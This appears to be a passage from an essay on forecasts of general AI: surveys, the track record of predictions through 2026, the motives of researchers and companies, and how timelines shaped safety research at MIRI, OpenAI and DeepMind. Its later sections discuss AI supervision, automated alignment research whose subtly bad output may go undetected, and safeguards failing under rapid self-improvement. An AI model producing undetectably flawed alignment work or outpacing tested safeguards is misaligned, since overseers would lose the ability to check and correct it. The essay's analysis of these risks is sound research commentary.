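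The institute itself blurred that difference in its first results. It asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but presented the answers as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. It changed its report after the critical forum post. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the new text states that the average expert predicts 23% of panellists will say the state of AI is closest to the rapid scenario. An expert could expect 23% of colleagues to say this while thinking the rapid scenario has almost no chance of being right.

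Even with these corrections, the date is surprisingly late. The panel's milestone leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to reach than HLMI. AI Impacts had found a median year of 2047 for HLMI before reasoning models or useful agents existed. The panel's date may be late because different people were asked and because agreement was required. Many panellists may also expect the current pace of progress to end soon, and their answers about METR's time horizon support this explanation.

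At the start of the survey, the institute told panellists that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling every seven months, which is close to the long-run trend. But the median expert didn't expect 8 hours until 2030. That is only about one and a quarter more doublings, so each would have to take more than two years. The experts' forecasts therefore followed the trend for eight months and then implied that it would slow to a quarter of its speed or less. Limits on chips and electricity, among other things, might slow it that much, but the measurements up to then had shown no sign of such a sharp break. The superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028 and the public in 2037.

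The panellists have slowly raised their estimates of AI's importance. The institute asks them to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of the people who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer.

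### The record of the older predictions

Nobody can yet check a forecast of general AI in 2047, but researchers have examined the accuracy of earlier forecasts. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI studied 95 predictions of human-level AI. These came from largely the same collection as the individual forecasts since 1950 that AI Impacts later analysed. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and then-current predictions looked much like those that had already failed.

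A date 15 to 25 years away is near enough to interest readers and far enough away that nobody will hold the predictor to account soon. Müller and Bostrom mentioned this pattern when they introduced their own survey, as a warning about its results. But the survey respondents of 2012 didn't fit it especially well, since their median was 27 years or more, and the date given by those of 2016 to 2022 stayed the same. Armstrong and Sotala had studied people who chose to publish a prediction, who usually have something striking to say, while a survey also reaches researchers who would never have volunteered a date.

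Their result is a reason to doubt the expertise behind any predicted date for general AI, early or late. It doesn't show that predictors are always too optimistic, because many of the predicted dates had not yet passed. Someone who says every year that general AI is 20 years away will be wrong for decades but, if general AI arrives, will have made a few guesses that were about right without having learned anything.

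### The record since 2024

Forecasts for the next year or two are easier to test, and most have predicted slower progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored predictions for the end of 2025. On five benchmarks related to AI research, the median forecast was mostly right. These forecasters weren't typical of the profession. Half expected HLMI by 2030, 90% expected it by 2040, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would have an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI describes them roughly as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Their success slightly supports people with short timelines, since someone can predict next year's benchmark scores by extrapolating a trend and still be wrong about where it eventually leads.

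In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked a wider range of forecasts, including his own, against what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026. Todd writes about AI and careers and is a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The table compares some of these forecasts with the results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming contest problems.

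| What they predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
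| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First solution by AI of a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical panellist missed by even more. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less.

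The largest error was in a forecast about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven problems for which a mathematical institute had offered a million dollars each. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though a full check of that result could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November settled another. The median forecast was about 28 years too late.

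Forecasters had not agreed much beforehand either. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

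Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He had also expected benchmark scores to rise by steady amounts, but low scores tend to grow exponentially. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and then adds two points every six months will predict 10%.

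The misses are less independent than they look in a list. Reasoning models improved mathematics, programming and time horizons together, and better products then brought in more money. A forecaster who underestimated reasoning models would have been too low on nearly every line of the table. The questions that resolved quickly are also mostly about sales or things a computer can check. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little visible effect on national output or employment by now. So the record supports earlier dates for automated programming and mathematics more strongly than for HLMI, which includes every kind of physical and social work.

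Some forecasters instead expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of their scenario with actual events. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had described, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 after more data came in. They were grading their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combine them. Averaging over individual predictions already gave 75% in February, but they thought it fairer to average over categories first. At 65% of the original speed, the scenario's transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, rather than happening within 2027.

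The scenario was also too slow in places. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was already speeding up its own development as much as it did in the scenario five months later. *AI 2027* described what they considered the single most likely course of events, though their median forecast was later. Many readers in 2025 took it for an extreme case, but it has turned out to be more accurate than most of the panel's forecasts.

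Todd found that the heads of the AI companies were the only group that had generally expected too much, and only by a little. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

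## Did evidence or self-interest move leading researchers and companies?

The heads of AI companies may have forecast fairly well because they knew more than others, but they also gain from predicting a short timeline whether or not it is right. Investors pay more for a share of a company that seems about to build general AI than for one that might do so in fifty years, and ambitious researchers would rather work there. Some critics give more weight to the influence of a community of donors, institutes and online forums that expected general AI early and spent years recruiting others to that view. Evidence, money and community would have changed different people's minds at different times, so the record of who changed their minds, and when, is a partial test of all three explanations.

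### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, settled on a date for general AI before he had anything to sell. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 that he had done so around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data would grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He thought this would make algorithms that could use more of both steadily more valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. He expected that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to general AI.

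While he was a researcher at University College London, Legg (2009) forecast when roughly human-level AI would arrive in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average of his distribution, with a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He expected the fastest supercomputers to perform about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second by 2020, and the first one reached that speed on the standard test in 2022. He thought finding the right algorithms was the harder problem. But he wrote that the brain seemed to use a form of reinforcement learning that computer scientists already understood, and he guessed that deep networks or related methods would be able to do the job of the cortex within ten years.

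In the comments, Carl Shulman, who worked on the risks of AI, asked how Legg could be 90% sure when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power gave similar dates, but admitted that this was probably a biased sample. Shulman then named a well-qualified skeptic, the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, and Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

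Legg's median forecast has barely changed since, although the range around it widened. In 2009 he gave at most a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2036, but in 2011 he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050, even if no war or disaster interrupted progress. He has also defined the milestone more precisely. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that he distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which could also produce a new scientific theory or a symphony. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

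Legg made his forecast nine years before he helped to found DeepMind, so the company's commercial interests can't have produced it. If anything, the forecast led to the company, because he took it seriously enough to go back to university for a doctorate in AI. But the forecast has stayed the same for more than twenty years, so it doesn't show that new evidence changed anyone's mind. Many people extrapolated computing power around 2000, and Legg is well known partly because his date still looks plausible.

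### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent deep learning, are better test cases because they changed their minds. Legg told TIME in 2023 that both had thought his prediction "pretty crazy". That year they came to expect human-level AI within five to twenty years.

In *Superintelligence*, a blog post about a January 2022 newspaper article, Bengio dismissed headlines such as one saying that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029. He wrote that the best researchers could not seriously make such predictions except in a science fiction film, and that they had no consensus about the future pace of progress. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to years or decades. He had previously held that nobody could name a date, not that the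 date was far off, but he now regarded human-level AI within years as a serious possibility.

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer thought so. In interviews that spring he gave two main reasons. First, GPT-4 seemed to have far more knowledge than any one person, although he guessed that it had at most about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, so he thought its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Second, many copies of a digital network can learn from different data and then pool what they learn by sharing the changes to their connections, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, through language. The second point had been true of neural networks for decades, so the new evidence was mainly how much knowledge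 the language models had.

Money doesn't explain either change well. Hinton left his job partly so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and Bengio was a professor in Montreal. Both were casting doubt on the value of their life's work. Bengio has since said that he had looked away from arguments about the risks because he wanted to feel good about his research. If so, self-interest had delayed his concern. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit for safer AI, with about $30 million from donors. He then had more to gain from concern about AI, but this was two years after he changed his mind.

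### Hassabis, and the forecasters who moved both ways

Demis Hassabis used to say that he and his co-founders saw DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project, ending around 2030. In October 2026 he told an interviewer that general AI was two to three years away. Kanchwala quotes his explanation in *'It's Soon'*: "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Hassabis defines general AI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

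*Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) compares the new estimate with his previous one of three to five years. Hassabis had said "three to five years" in an interview as early as January 2025, which meant 2028 to 2030. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives the new range as 2028 or 2029. He has therefore dropped only 2030 from his forecast, and most of the apparent cut is due to time passing.

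Other people have said that they were wrong. Ajeya Cotra wrote down her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and by early March she found the ones about software engineering "much too conservative". In March 2025 Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he concluded that he had underestimated the pace. On 19 November Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research.

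These admissions are more convincing because forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, short timelines spread through the AI world after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then timelines lengthened again in the second half of 2025. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* reported in January 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo now expected his scenario to take until about 2030, less than a year after he had put 2027 in its title. He then moved his forecast earlier again during 2026.

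Someone who wanted only to sell a product or alarm the public would have avoided the embarrassment of moving their forecast later. Kokotajlo had also shown that he would act against his financial interests when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. Still, people who read the same websites can become gloomy or excited together. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a "vibe shift", and lists rising revenue and METR's graph alongside disappointments such as AI's difficulty in running a business.

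### Companies that planned to build it

University researchers could ignore general AI because their jobs didn't require an opinion about it, but at DeepMind the subject came up in job interviews. Legg told TIME that he would talk to applicants about how soon general AI could arrive and what might go wrong, to "see how they react to it", because many people found the topic completely bonkers. He also started an internal group for people interested in general AI, which by 2023 had about 600 members, around a quarter of the staff.

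Even at DeepMind, preparing for general AI took time to become a normal career. The first person the company hired to work on AI safety, in about 2013, agreed to spend only part of his time on it because he feared that giving up other research would damage his career. In 2009, Legg had written that most researchers he knew who worked on general AI left it out of their papers so that other academics wouldn't call them cranks.

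OpenAI planned for general AI in its Charter, published in April 2018. The Charter defines general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and makes it the company's mission to ensure that such systems benefit everyone. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would vary by case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To use that trigger, OpenAI would have to forecast when general AI was likely to arrive.

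General AI also became a term in contracts, so lawyers and accountants needed a view on what it was, whether or not they accepted Good's argument. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, but its rights covered only technology that came before general AI, and OpenAI's board would decide when general AI had been reached. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition, which a system would meet once it could generate about $100 billion in profit. When they renegotiated in October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached general AI.

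In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that general AI could come soon or far in the future, and that progress afterwards could be slow or fast. He said many people at the company thought the safest combination was an early arrival followed by slow progress, because an early arrival would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump and might make it easier for developers to coordinate. He also wanted to release systems gradually so that society could adapt. The argument may be right, but OpenAI already had commercial reasons to build general AI early and sell each version along the way.

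Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a March 2023 statement on safety, the company said AI's effects might be comparable to those of the industrial and scientific revolutions and could begin within the coming decade. Its founders thought that a laboratory had to work with the most capable models to learn how to make them safe. This belief gave them a reason to compete in a race they considered dangerous, and the reason is stronger if general AI is near.

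In September 2026, Google DeepMind said that general AI was close and opened an institute to study what should follow, including safety and how to give everyone a share of the growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's release. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. No leading laboratory paused. Musk had set up a new AI company, xAI, that month, and a pause by its competitors would have helped it catch up.

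On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg. Neither text gave a date for general AI. The one-sentence statement also didn't ask for any particular action, so signing it required little of a company head.

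The 2015 letter was cautious, but in 2023 the heads of the three leading laboratories signed a statement warning of extinction from AI. Some of the risks they had in mind, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, don't require general AI, so the signatures are better evidence that they were concerned than of when they expected general AI to arrive.

### The commercial explanation

Critics point to the companies' commercial motives. Paris Marx, a technology writer, has called the apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products look more powerful and distracts from their ordinary harms (Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for a pause only days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and not long after investors valued it at nearly $1 trillion.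 Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

Company heads give earlier dates for general AI than people without a stake, as we would expect if commercial interest shapes forecasts. TIME reported that in August 2023 Amodei expected "human-level" AI within two to three years, and that Altman expected general AI within four or five. Two months later, AI researchers' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts this remark with a survey of experts.

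Different definitions explain only part of the gap. In 2023 Amodei described a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour, which is far below HLMI. But his 2025 description was close to HLMI for mental work.

But some forecasters outside the companies give earlier dates than the companies do. The AI Futures Project sells nothing and opposes the AI race, yet its forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Commercial interest does not easily explain their forecast, or why the forecasts of company heads have come true only a little late. If it explained short timelines, people at every large AI company should have had them, yet Yann LeCun was one of the best-known skeptics throughout his years as Meta's chief AI scientist.

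Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some of the founders' private emails, which are useful evidence because they weren't written to impress customers. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk about his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they worried about giving Musk too much control as well. They were arguing about who would run general AI years before they had a product. They were also rivals for control of the company, but the argument makes sense only if they took the prospect of general AI seriously.

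The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes videos in which current and former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind insist that their fears are sincere and not marketing. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter about slowing the automation of AI research. The article also reports that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because a company that sells shares can get into legal trouble for leaving out a risk but seldom for including one.

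Sincerity doesn't settle whether evidence or self-interest moved researchers and companies. A company can come to favor short timelines without anyone lying, by hiring people who already believe in them, promoting the most enthusiastic and losing the doubters. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge suggested this explanation in Fortune (2025), saying that someone who is very optimistic about present techniques is more likely to work at a company that is spending heavily on them. Legg's interview questions would have had a similar effect.

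### The social explanation

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, and in the study of threats to humanity's survival. They argue that its members built a research field and a set of beliefs together. Web forums and career advisers brought people in, forecasts of general AI made the subject urgent, and grants and prizes rewarded work that shared the field's assumptions. Members then took these assumptions into jobs in companies, universities and government.

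The network of donors and founders was certainly small. Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first large investment round. Musk invested in DeepMind, paid for the 2015 grants and co-founded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who later married Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. It also gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million the year before the center's statement on extinction. Donors had acted on arguments before there was much technical evidence, and GiveWell had relied on Bostrom's reasoning that a machine could go quickly from human-level ability to far beyond it.

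The journalist Karen Hao takes the criticism further in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. She compares belief in general AI to a religion. In her account, the people who expect paradise and the people who expect catastrophe both believe that general AI is coming and will change everything. She writes that this shared belief has helped OpenAI justify its enormous demands for money, data, labour and electricity. She also argues that the company can describe its goal differently to different audiences because the term has no fixed meaning.

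This explains some things that financial motives can't, including the AI Futures Project and the earnest emails of 2015. It also best explains why a laboratory aiming to build general AI existed in 2010, when the technical case was weak. But showing where a belief came from doesn't show that it is wrong. The community could have spread a true forecast in the same way as a false one, and its members have recently predicted AI progress better than most outsiders.

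Social pressure also helped keep the profession's timelines long, because for decades researchers who took general AI seriously risked ridicule. That pressure has weakened. In an opinion article for Common Dreams, a co-author of an interview study of AI researchers wrote that academics now organise workshops on self-improving AI at top conferences, a topic that would have got people "laughed out of the room" a few years ago.

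### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about these pressures and about their expectations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had worked at one before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits.

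Twenty of the researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and seventeen described much the same route to it, from coding assistants to systems that work independently. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

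One participant, a former company researcher, attributed the divide to direct experience, saying that people inside the laboratories remember what models could do two and four years ago and which objections from that time proved false. Others described what each workplace rewards. Company staff said that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, and one employee thought that academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. A professor called skepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a doctoral student said that people who raised such ideas there risked looking like crackpots. The skeptics replied that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. A start-up founder said that the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion or so every year, which depends on managing investors' expectations.

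Experience inside a company can justify only part of the difference in forecast dates. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for about six months before its release. That could reasonably make their forecasts a little earlier or more confident, but the company heads' dates were about twenty years earlier than the profession's.

Former employees might help to separate the explanations. They have seen the same models as current staff but no longer depend on the company for a salary, though some still own its shares. Agreement with current staff would suggest that experience matters more than pay, and agreement with academics would suggest the reverse. Field and colleagues found mixed views among former employees, but their sample included only four, and people who leave a company may have disagreed with their colleagues from the start.

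The sample is also unusual. Of the 182 people invited, 14% took part, and the team found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or personal contacts. One author classified the themes alone, and the AI model Claude sorted the participants' positions. The interviews are a good source on how researchers explain the divide, but they can't reliably show how large it is across the profession.

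### How far the explanations can be separated

Timing helps answer this question most clearly for the profession as a whole. Between 2016 and 2022, the surveys' median date for HLMI moved by only one year, even though donors were paying for institutes and fellowships and Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI. If money or recruitment had been enough to change ordinary researchers' minds, the date should have moved more in that period. Instead, it moved by 13 years soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, when researchers could try the systems for themselves. Most of the people surveyed also had no general AI company to promote.

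The scaling law and GPT-3 were both good evidence, but neither changed the date researchers forecast for general AI. Researchers seem to have responded more to systems they could use than to results they could read about. They may also have responded to each other. Hinton's resignation and both open statements came before the survey of October 2023, and Yudkowsky's story of the smoke-filled room suggests that people find it easier to voice alarm once someone they respect has done so. The surveys can't separate the effect of GPT-4 on the 13-year change in the forecast from the effect of Hinton's resignation.

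For the companies, the explanations are harder to separate, because each has strengthened the others. Legg and Hassabis expected general AI before they had investors, and investors who shared that expectation paid for the research. The research produced evidence, which attracted more money and convinced more people. Commercial interest is a reason to expect company heads' predicted dates to be somewhat early, though the recent record suggests they are early by months rather than decades. The change of view among people such as Hinton and Bengio still deserves attention, because they had little to gain by it.

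## How did shorter timelines change what was worth studying?

Someone who comes to expect general AI within ten years has to consider that research taking eight years may finish too late to be useful. For example, a funder might have to choose between two safety projects that cost the same. One produces results worth 1 after two years, and the other produces results worth 3 after eight years. If results that come after general AI are worth nothing, each project's expected value is its payoff multiplied by the chance that it finishes before general AI arrives.

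| Chance of general AI within 2 years | Chance within 8 years | Value of quick project | Value of slow project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.98 | 2.70 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In general, the slow project is the better choice if

$$V_{\text{slow}}\,(1-P_{\text{slow}}) > V_{\text{quick}}\,(1-P_{\text{quick}})$$

Here *V* is a project's payoff and *P* is the chance that general AI arrives before the project ends. With payoffs of 3 and 1, the projects break even if general AI, having failed to arrive in the first two years, has a two-thirds chance of arriving in the next six. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 17% a year, or a median less than four years away. A funder whose median is ten years away should therefore still choose the slow project if it is worth three times as much. But the choice depends as much on a guess about payoffs as on the timeline. If the slow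 project is worth only one and a half times as much, the break-even chance falls to about 6.5% a year, and the same funder would be roughly indifferent.

Even in the second row of the table, there is a one-in-five chance that general AI takes more than eight years, in which case the slow project delivers its full value. A whole field can fund both quick and slow projects, and probably should, because the tenth quick project is usually worth less than the first.

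AI might also do part of the slow research. Suppose it cuts the slow project from eight years to four, and the chance of general AI within four years is 50%. The slow project is then worth 1.50, almost twice as much as the quick one. But AI that speeds up safety research probably speeds up other AI research too, which brings general AI closer. AI may help other research more, because it has improved fastest at work a computer can check, and nobody has an automatic test for a good theory of alignment.

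### Alignment for current methods

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who was finishing a doctorate in learning theory, suggested that general AI might be like the systems researchers already had. This was his answer to people who thought nobody could prepare for general AI without knowing what it would be like. He called general AI "prosaic" if developers could build it without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, and he put the chance of that at more than 10%. If it happened, researchers would learn little along the way that made alignment easier, so they had no good reason to wait.

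Christiano admitted that many details were unknown, but believed they mattered less than people thought. Suppose each possible design of general AI needs a completely different approach to alignment, and the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one. A researcher who bets on that design has a 25% chance of doing useful work. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make the research at most four times as productive, which is a modest gain if it means waiting years to start.

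He also argued that short timelines strengthened the case. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was about ten times as important if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues had also estimated a tenfold difference in total work. If general AI did arrive that soon, developers were also more likely to have built it with methods they already knew.

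Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning such systems was probably impossible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that nobody can solve a problem. He added that if they were right, it would be worth finding out early, because the world would then have to rely on agreements not to build such systems.

Christiano went on to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). His bet has turned out well so far. The most capable systems of 2026 are large neural networks trained by prediction and reinforcement learning, which researchers were already using in 2016, and the method of learning from human comparisons that he helped develop became standard. But he expected developers to train general AI mainly by reinforcement learning, whereas language models first acquired most of their knowledge by predicting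 text.

### MIRI gives up on its long programme

In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's senior staff also reported that they considered shorter timelines more likely than before, partly because AI research had become more exciting and better funded. But they drew a different conclusion about what to study. They continued their theoretical work on agents and started a second programme, most of it unpublished, to find a new foundation for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The work was slow, but it could have been hugely valuable because it might have replaced the methods the rest of the field was using.

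Three years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the programme had "largely failed". MIRI's director, Nate Soares, explained that he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because progress was too slow given when they expected general AI to arrive. He wrote that alignment research was "working under a deadline", so a team making slow progress should give up and try something else.

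Soares didn't know whether the programme had failed because of how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Outsiders can't tell either, since MIRI kept most of the work private. The failure is therefore poor evidence that slow research in general can't succeed, but it shows how a timeline can end a project that its staff might otherwise have continued. MIRI's older theoretical work, which it had published, continued on a smaller scale.

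In 2023 MIRI went further and expected to prioritize policy and public communication over research (MIRI, 2024). It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until it was much better understood. ChatGPT had made officials more willing to discuss the danger, so an agreement seemed less hopeless than before.

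Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should use the time to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. That would take far longer than eight years, but they were trying to reduce *P* in the inequality rather than choose research to fit it. One reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and discourage people from technical research that might have solved the problem.

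### OpenAI's four-year deadline

OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI planned to have AI do the slow research, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then.

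The team's intermediate goal was an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. People would only have to align that system, and many copies of it could then work on aligning more powerful ones. The plan would shorten an eight-year problem, but people would have to trust the automated researcher before it had solved the problem of how to make AI trustworthy. A subtly bad result in alignment theory is also hard to spot.

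The team did find a way to study part of this problem with existing models. People will eventually have to supervise systems that know more than they do, so Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used a weak model to supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including the wrong answers. GPT-4 didn't copy all the mistakes. When the training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, it usually performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The approach worked much less well when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to what alignment needs.

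The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. The failure therefore shows that a company can believe superintelligence may be near and still put its short-term products ahead of preparing for it. It is weak evidence about whether four years was a realistic deadline.

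### Google DeepMind states its assumptions

Google DeepMind published a long account of its approach to general AI safety in April 2025. In it, Rohin Shah and colleagues wrote that they were highly uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030. They were planning for systems that matched the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Because of the uncertainty, they wanted an "anytime" approach, meaning that the company could put its safeguards in place quickly whenever they became necessary. They therefore concentrated on measures that engineers could add to existing ways of training and running AI. A safeguard that required a completely new kind of AI, however good in theory, would be useless if general AI arrived early.

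The approach also assumes that developers will keep using roughly the present methods, that AI can surpass human ability, and that it may speed up its own development. It further assumes that abilities will grow without a very large sudden jump relative to the effort put into them. The approach relies heavily on this last assumption, because it allows researchers to test a safeguard on this year's model and learn something about next year's. If automated AI research progressed so fast that a model was far beyond anything its developers had tested, the safeguards might fail when they were most needed. Shah and colleagues were open about this, so critics can say exactly where they disagree.

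### Rules that don't need a date

Since 2023 leading AI companies have also published safety frameworks. For each dangerous ability, a framework sets a threshold and lists the safeguards the company should have in place once a model reaches it. The company tests its models during development to check whether they have reached a threshold.

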